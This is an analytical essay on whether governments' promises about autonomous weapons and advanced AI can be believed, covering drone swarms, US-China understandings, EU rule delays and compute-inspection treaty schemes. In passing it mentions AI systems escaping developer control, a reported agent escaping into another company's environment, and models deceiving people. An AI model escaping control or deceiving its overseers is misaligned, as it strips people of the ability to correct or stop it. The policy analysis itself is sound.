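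China has meanwhile developed the technology. In 2017 a state-owned company flew a swarm of 119 drones. The analyst Elsa Kania noted that the Chinese air force published details of an autonomous drone swarm contest on the same day as the 2018 announcement. In 2019 the American defense secretary, Mark Esper, said that Chinese companies were selling drones they advertised as capable of fully autonomous lethal strikes. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the military displayed uncrewed combat aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted fighters.

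This evidence is limited because advertisers exaggerate, Esper had a political interest in the claim, and spectators at a parade cannot tell whether a person would choose an aircraft's targets. Chinese diplomats could also argue that banning the most dangerous weapons first is a sensible way to start, and that Washington has not accepted even that. But China's support for a ban did not mean it had lost interest in autonomous weapons. A government that planned to build them could propose this treaty as easily as one that did not, so the proposal's likelihood ratio is close to 1. China abstained when the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023.

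### Russia

Russia has promised less, arguing that existing laws of war are enough and voting against the 2023 resolution. It has gone furthest in using autonomy in combat. CSIS describes the V2U as a Russian attack drone that its makers keep improving and that is meant to find its own targets. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, using a commercially available Nvidia computer module.

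How autonomous the drone is in practice remains uncertain. CSIS says nobody has fielded a drone that handles every step of a mission alone, and that Russia has come closest, but later in the same paper it says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Ukraine also has reasons to emphasize the danger. Even so, Russia's refusal to accept new limits was a better guide to Russian plans than China's offer to ban a weapon that hardly anyone wants was to Chinese plans.

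### Two understandings between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to both governments' accounts. The understanding is a sentence in each account, with no definitions and no means of checking it. But both governments published it, so neither can easily deny having agreed to it.

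The sentence covers the decision to launch, but not AI that warns of an incoming attack, selects targets for warheads or advises a leader who has only minutes to decide. Two months earlier, at a conference in Seoul, about 60 governments had endorsed a broader, non-binding text that called for human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out nuclear decisions. China, which later made the narrower promise, did not endorse the Seoul text, though its reasons may have had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

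The United States has since rescinded some of the written policy supporting its side of the understanding. A Biden memorandum of October 2024 and its accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to remove people from critical steps in nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance", and its public text does not mention nuclear weapons, though a classified annex may. Congress separately declared in December 2024 that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires human action.

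Nothing suggests that Washington wants to automate a nuclear launch. The Senate committee's draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Like the Lima sentence, it would still allow AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what they had agreed about military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In a single television interview he gave three versions, using the administration's term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI:

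| Bessent's version | What it would rule out |
|---|---|
| Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Possibly any strike that a machine decides on alone |
| AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Autonomous control of large actions, but not of small ones |
| No "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | An operation that a machine starts by itself |

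The first version could bar the V2U, while the third would allow almost any weapon as long as a person ordered the attack. The Reuters story quotes neither an agreed text nor a Chinese official. Bessent is not responsible for weapons, and he had a reason to make the understanding sound strong because he was presenting it as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. Without a text that Beijing also accepts, an observer can safely assume only the third version, which neither military had shown any sign of wanting to violate.

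### Keeping the promise with 20,000 autonomous drones

A hypothetical example shows how little the weakest promise restricts an army. In its first year, the army has 1,000 attack drones, and a pilot guides each one to a target. Four years later, it has 20,000 autonomous drones and sends them out in 40 missions of 500. For each mission, a commander chooses an area, a six-hour period and a type of target, such as armored vehicles. Software then finds the targets and assigns a drone to each, and nobody approves the individual strikes.

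| | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 0 | 20,000 |
| Strikes | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Human decisions to attack | 1,000 | 40 |
| Strikes per human decision | 1 | 500 |
| "No major operation without a human" | Kept | Kept |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Kept | Kept, if senior officials approve the drones |
| "Meaningful human control" | Kept | Disputed |
| A person approves every target | Kept | Broken |

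The army could add a supervisor with a stop button to each mission. If the 500 strikes are spread evenly over six hours, the supervisor has 43 seconds to consider each one. If half of them come in the first twenty minutes, the supervisor has less than five seconds for each of those. The army could then truthfully report that a human oversaw every strike, although the supervisor would seldom have time to stop a mistaken one.

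An army that planned to reach year 5 could sincerely make any of the first three promises in the table, though the third is debatable. An observer would therefore learn almost nothing from any of them about how many autonomous drones the army will buy. The promise to have a person approve every target is much more informative, because an army with these plans would have to refuse it or lie.

That promise would also require a builder to give up something it wants. A remotely piloted drone is useless when an enemy jams its radio link, and CSIS estimates that a strike with one small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people. Autonomy solves both problems. Armed forces that expect heavy jamming therefore have a strong reason to prefer vaguer wording, even if they mean to be careful.

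### Why a breach would be hard to see

Outsiders would struggle to check the stricter promise even if a government made it. A drone that needs its operator's approval before striking may look exactly like one that does not, and may come from the same factory. Satellites and inspectors' measurements cannot show whether a person chooses a drone's targets. Here the distinguishability problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe is between two military uses of the same machine.

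Under the American directive, the difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can depend on intent. A semi-autonomous weapon avoids senior review if the military does not intend it to operate autonomously in any mode. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points to weapons that could operate autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. An army could move such weapons into the autonomous category by changing an instruction to its troops or updating the whole fleet's software overnight, without building anything new.

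A breach might be accidental. Wood and Hamilton explain that armed forces have good reason to retrain AI models on fresh battlefield data, but small changes in training can alter a model's behavior in ways that are hard to interpret. Testing a new version can take longer than making the next one. The directive requires a new senior review only when a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings differ *substantially* from what officials approved. If a program retrained its model every week, its staff would have to make that judgment 52 times a year, and one mistake could put an unapproved weapon in the field.

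Wood and Hamilton propose placing military legal and operational advisers inside defense companies, so that review runs alongside development. That might catch such mistakes earlier. It would not help foreign governments, since the companies would choose when to ask for advice and reporting to outsiders would not be the advisers' job.

The software that chooses targets may run outside the weapon. CSIS argues that the program that combines sensor data, picks targets and assigns drones to them is itself becoming the autonomous weapon, and wants the directive to cover it explicitly. Ukraine's Delta system already links hundreds of types of drone, though people still decide whether to attack. An inspector who took apart a drone from such a network could find nothing to show whether a person or a program had sent it.

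Combat provides some evidence of how much control people keep over weapons. A drone that keeps flying toward a vehicle after its radio link fails must be steering itself, but its pilot may have selected the vehicle before losing contact. This kind of automatic homing is already routine in Ukraine. Investigators would need the drone's records to tell whether the pilot or the drone chose the target, and the armed force that used the drone keeps those records.

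The Senate committee's requirement to log how weapons choose their targets would therefore help American investigators more than foreign ones. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on whether any particular weapon had gone through the directive's review. But Congress has required annual reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. China has no independent legislature or press that could force a similar disclosure, so the first full account of a Chinese breach would probably have to come from a defector, as the first full account of the Soviet germ program did.

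## Reading governments' stated caution about advanced AI

No government appears to have promised not to build superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at practically all mental work. Governments' statements about advanced AI are mostly warnings, and a government can warn of a danger while building it, as the three depositary powers of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did with nuclear arsenals.

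Some legislators want an outright renunciation. In September 2026 more than 70 British lawmakers asked Andy Burnham's government to back a bill banning superintelligence, and it replied that a ban was the wrong approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a pause on advanced AI, with up to 20 years in prison for violators (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). A commentary from RUSI, a British defense think tank, urges Britain to ban the work on its own soil first and then recruit other states. That would be the closest thing to Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons, and Britain would be giving something up, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

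### What Beijing has said

Xi Jinping gave China's most prominent warning at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for measures to "forestall loss of control". Specialists use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer correct or switch off an AI system.

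Xi spoke of innovation first and risk second. All his promises with specific numbers were about spreading the technology, such as 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and an AI weather-warning system for 30 states. He offered no limit on what Chinese companies or the Chinese army may build.

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had made a similar case at Davos in January 2025. He warned that disorderly competition between countries would become a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore, and said China would not join in "excessive international competition", according to the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025). Ding compared safety to a car's brakes, which a driver must trust before accelerating, so he saw caution partly as a way to go faster. He also recommended the UN's record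 on nuclear safety and biosecurity as a model, although the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

The Chinese foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported talks on an international institution to govern AI. In 2025 a group of Chinese research institutions set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in exchanges with foreign safety institutes but does not regulate anyone.

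The most detailed Chinese document is the nonbinding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, which experts drafted under the internet regulator. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in it, including terrorists learning to make weapons from AI and people losing control of AI systems. The drafters suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

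### American commitments and their reversal

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced that seven companies had volunteered to test their models before release. In October Biden ordered developers to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. A few days later about thirty governments, including those of the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which said that AI should be safe and that its risks called for international cooperation.

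President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. In February the United States and Britain declined to sign the statement from an AI summit in Paris, though China signed it. Biden's caution may have been sincere, but it rested on an order that the next president could cancel with a signature. Anyone who used that caution in 2023 to forecast American policy for 2026 would have been wrong.

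Trump then moved partway back toward talks with China. The two governments had held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, after a summit in San Francisco the previous autumn (Fudan University). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The next official talks devoted only to AI were planned for mid-September 2026, more than two years later (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*).

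During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match almost word for word, but the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House also said that both sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text contains no sign of that agreement, which is a reason to wait for both versions before relying on either.

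Nobody has said what kind of incident would require a call. Tests in which models misbehave would be a natural place to start. CISS, a think tank at Tsinghua University, cites one in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A call may also go unanswered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said Beijing had refused a call from the defense secretary.

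Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xiong's report for the Chinese state news agency, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call for coordination on AI's security risks but mentions no mechanism. On the same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "anything to control and stifle SI". Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as rejecting "globalist regulation", while IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as rejecting "robust regulation". The wording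 matters because a government that objects only to "globalist" rules might still regulate its own companies.

### Europe's postponed rules

The European Union has gone furthest in turning caution into law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Companies were due to meet most of these duties from August 2026, but six days before the deadline, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

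Anyone who used the original act to predict when its rules would apply was wrong by sixteen months. But nobody lied, and the argument over the delay was public. Officials said that the technical standards were not ready, and companies lobbied for more time. The United States and Russia also destroyed their chemical weapons late, but inspectors could measure their progress, whereas compliance with a postponed rule can't be measured until the rule applies.

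The act also exempts military and national security systems, so even perfect compliance would say little about what European armies build.

### What they are building

American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the capacity in the large AI clusters it had identified, and China about 15%. At the start of 2026, the four biggest American spenders planned to invest more than $600 billion that year, mostly in data centers and their chips.

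The US government is also trying to limit China's supply of chips. The best Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can license is the H200, a second-tier product. Bessent told an interviewer that they were ordering few H200s while China built its own chips. AsiaOne reported that in November the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to chips in overseas data centers too.

Chinese policy puts more weight on using AI widely. The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot release many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and modify them. Xi's speech encouraged this, but it fits awkwardly with his warning, because a developer can't recall a model that others have already copied, and Framework 2.0 itself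 says open models will make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The United States also encourages open-weight models, though its leading companies mostly keep their strongest ones closed.

Both armed forces are adopting AI quickly, as their drone programs show. The rules that bind developers leave out much of the work that Xi's warning seems to be about:

| | Main duties on developers | What falls outside |
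|---|---|---|
| China | Companies offering chatbots and similar services to the public must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. | Models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China |
| United States | A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Federal officials rely mostly on informal pressure. | Most developers below the law's size threshold. Trump has also told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. |
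| European Union | Developers of the most powerful models must assess risks and report serious incidents. | Military and national security systems |

An AI system that escaped its developer's control might well do so during training or internal use, the stage Chinese law covers least. A government seriously worried about losing control would eventually have to regulate unreleased models, so an outsider could watch for such a rule.

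### Whether Chinese caution is sincere

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, thinks Beijing is open to a deal. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements going back to 2017. In 2023 China's UN ambassador said that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". The leaders of China's AI safety association include senior scientists who have warned of human extinction or "existential risks". Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, has said that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people.

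MIRI's memo is of limited value because it includes only statements that support its case. It quotes Ding's remark about the rhino but omits his remark about brakes. An equally encouraging list of statements from Washington in 2023, led by Biden's order and the Bletchley Declaration, would have been a bad guide to the next three years.

Sheehan and Singer, who study China at the Carnegie Endowment, have better evidence, because they look at what officials tell one another. Framework 2.0 has an official English translation, but they conclude its main audience is Chinese. Officials released it during a domestic cybersecurity week and took a different, vaguer initiative to the UN a few days later. Chinese officials also act on these documents, which they would have little reason to do if they were only performing for foreigners. Four months after the framework's first version, the standards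 body that issued it published a plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, on labeling AI-generated content, are already in effect.

The same article also supports a less flattering reading, in which Chinese regulators have built a serious system to keep chatbots from discussing subjects such as Tiananmen Square, and foreigners misunderstand what the regulators mean by "safety". Sheehan and Singer write that control over politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the 2024 standard that companies use to test their chatbots lists content that violates "core socialist values" first among the risks.

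These two readings can both be true. A party that wants to control everything has its own reason to fear a machine that nobody controls, so its motive could be entirely political and its fear still real. But the motive affects how far the caution would extend. Officials who worry mainly about public opinion might never inspect a laboratory whose model has no public users.

A third possibility is that Beijing talks about risk to buy time while it catches up. Xi's speech gives this some support, since he asked countries to oppose "overstretching" national security, which in practice is a complaint about American chip controls. But a government playing for time would be expected to propose slowing the leader down, for example with a cap on the size of training runs, and China has not. Tsinghua CISS complains that Beijing has not published a clear agenda for the new dialogue. Geopolitechs' *China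 Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests an explanation that fits better. In the earlier round, Beijing seemed to want the talks mainly to steady relations with Washington, much as it had used climate talks.

Xi's warning is weak evidence that China would accept verified limits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 20% chance China would accept them, and that a government that would accept them is 1.5 times as likely to give such a speech as one that wouldn't. The speech should then raise the observer's estimate to 27%. A ratio much above 1.5 is hard to defend, because a government with no intention of accepting limits would also want to sound responsible, especially to developing countries it hopes to supply.

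### Whether the race is as advertised

American officials' claim that China would overtake the United States if Washington adopted many AI restrictions also deserves a test. Trump has made this argument, and ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes him as saying "Whoever wins with AI wins". ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he was reluctant to add new safeguards at the September summit for the same reason.

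This is also weak evidence, because an official who simply disliked regulation would say the same thing whether or not China was racing, and so would a company that wanted fewer rules or more government contracts. Bessent's statements are also in tension with each other. He said that a technological lead was America's best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use for cyberattacks, but also that China was probably many years behind in chips. If the second claim is right, the United States could slow down for some months without losing its lead. Anyone who still sees the race as urgent has to argue that China is close despite its chips. That may be true of its models, but then the chip controls are achieving less than officials say.

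American leaders have misjudged an arms race before. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but within about a year satellite images showed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles. Soviet officials likewise justified their germ weapons by pointing to an American program that had ended.

China may still be competing. Ding's promise to avoid excessive competition is no more reliable than Trump's slogan, and Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing gives more weight to development than to risk in both its statements and its actions. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators say Washington asked for talks because it fears it is losing. Each side treats the other's willingness to talk as weakness, so neither learns much from it.

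### The four predictions applied to AI

Current statements about AI do badly on nearly all of the conditions that should make a pledge more informative or more likely to hold:

| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the statement to an insincere government | Almost none | Almost none. A dialogue and a telephone line give up no chips or models. | Some. Companies had already begun paying to comply. |
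| Whether outsiders could see a breach | Hardly. The speeches set no limit to break, and regulators publish little. | Partly. Courts, reporters and company staff reveal a lot, but there is no national limit to break. | Mostly, because both the law and its delays are public |
| Whether risky AI work looks different from ordinary work | Poorly. The same chips train a dangerous model and run a harmless one. | Poorly, for the same reason | A little better. The law singles out models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. |
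| Value the government sees in AI | Very high, for growth and for the army | Very high | High, though few European companies build leading models |

For China and the United States, the top two rows look like the Soviet Union's position when it signed the BWC, though neither country has made a promise as explicit as the one the Soviet Union broke. The cases are similar in how little a government's statements reveal, and this similarity is not evidence that either government is lying.

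Value could change faster than the other rows. American officials gave up germ weapons partly because they couldn't confine them to a target, and a leader who came to believe that nobody could control a superintelligent system would have a similar reason to stop. Trump said in November that AI is "almost completely good". Xi's private view is unknown. If the archives ever open, the most useful evidence will be what advisers told Xi about whether the Chinese army could do without AI.

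### Acts that would tell outsiders more

A government could give better evidence of its caution by reporting one of its own embarrassing incidents over the new channel. Setting up the line required no sacrifice, but admitting that a state laboratory had lost control of a system would damage the government's prestige and might invite foreign pressure. The first such call, if either side ever makes one, will be stronger evidence than the agreement. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process".

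Giving up a training run would be a larger sacrifice. A run of 10^27 calculations takes roughly 700 million hours of computing on the kind of chip Nvidia sold in 2023, which would cost about $1.4 billion at $2 an hour. The real cost to a government or company would be smaller, since it could put the chips to other paying work. But it would lose time against its rivals, which an insincere builder wants to avoid.

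In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown, and OpenAI also cut back as Sam Altman said that competition was no excuse for recklessness, ABC News reported. Outsiders had no way to measure how much either American company had slowed. Satellite images can be used to estimate a data center's power use, but a building full of chips answering customers' questions looks much like one training a new model.

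That is the case for inspected data centers. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would cap the number of calculations in a training run. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what the chips were doing. The method starts from simple arithmetic:

calculations = number of chips × top speed of each × share of top speed achieved × time

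A 2023 chip can do about 10^15 calculations a second and might average 40% of that in training. If the treaty's cap were 10^26 calculations, a site with 1,000 such chips would need about eight years to reach it, one with 10,000 chips nine or ten months, and one with 100,000 chips a month. Inspectors could therefore largely ignore small sites but would have to watch large ones almost continuously. Large sites are fairly easy to find because they use as much electricity as a city.

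Counting the chips is only the first step. Inspectors then have to account for their time, much as the IAEA accounted for South Africa's uranium:

chip-hours available = training + answering users + idle time + unexplained

A million chips supply 720 million chip-hours in thirty days. If inspectors can account for all but 5% of those hours, 36 million are left unexplained. A forbidden training run needs about 69 million, so a cheat could in principle hide one every two months. This would be harder in practice because training needs thousands of chips wired closely together, and the unexplained hours would be scattered over many buildings.

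Researchers have suggested checking declared training by having the machines save a copy of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors pick a few intervals at random and watch a trusted computer repeat the work between one copy and the next. If the result matches, the chips very probably did what their owner said. If a tenth of a site's chips were secretly doing something else, examining just 30 chips at random would have a 96% chance of catching at least one.

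Scher and colleagues think their scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that better AI methods could weaken it. By one estimate, the number of calculations needed to reach a given performance falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a cap of 10^26 calculations would, two years after signing, allow a model as capable as one that needed nine times as many at signing. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap, each time persuading governments that had built their economies around what it still allowed.

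The plan to ban dangerous research as well as large training runs looks much weaker. A researcher developing a better training method needs only an office and a modest number of chips, and to an observer could be working on a translation program. That kind of work fits Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" for arms control very well.

Inspections could also expose too much, because data centers hold customers' records, trade secrets and sometimes military work. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem in weapons talks. Sealed devices like the missile sensor used under the INF treaty could help by reporting only whether a site has passed, but nobody has yet built one that both the United States and China would trust. According to the proposal, governments lack the political will in any case.

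### Where the weapons comparison fails

The largest difference between germ weapons and advanced AI is who builds them. When Nixon renounced germ weapons, the Army obeyed, because the government owned the laboratories and the stocks. Companies own most advanced AI. A president could sincerely promise that the United States would not build superintelligence, but the promise would not predict what gets built until Congress or an agency made companies keep it. The government may not even know what those companies are building.

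Governments' control over private developers is a matter of degree. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses private industry by requiring each member to pass laws that bind its own companies and to admit inspectors to private plants. Governments can also act without a law. In 2026 the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The administration had earlier punished the company for refusing to lift its own limits on weapons. The US government can therefore influence developers, and it has pushed once for more restraint and once for less.

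Outsiders can learn more about AI development when private companies do it, because companies need customers, investors and staff who could work elsewhere, so they can't keep very quiet. In September an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over safety risks, which no scientist at Biopreparat could have done without defecting. Chinese companies also publish a lot, though their employees would take a greater risk in accusing the state. A secret program in the American or Chinese government's own laboratories would be much harder to spot, and it would probably use what the companies had already learned.

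AI also has no finished object to give up, whereas South Africa could melt down its six bombs and let the IAEA trace the metal. A developer that deletes a model may have copies, and the people who trained it can train it again faster. There is no agreed line between useful and forbidden systems, and the White House's habit of calling all AI "super intelligence" makes it harder to draw one. A promise to halt superintelligence could therefore be interpreted as anything from a sweeping ban to no restriction at all.

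Finally, the danger that Xi described would also threaten the state that built the technology. An arsenal mostly threatens other people, so a state that gives one up takes a risk for the benefit of its neighbors. RUSI's commentary argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. If leaders believed that, restraint would need much less enforcement than a ban on nerve gas does. But they also tend to believe that their own side would manage the technology better than the other, and as long as they do, the fear of losing control gives them another reason to build it first.
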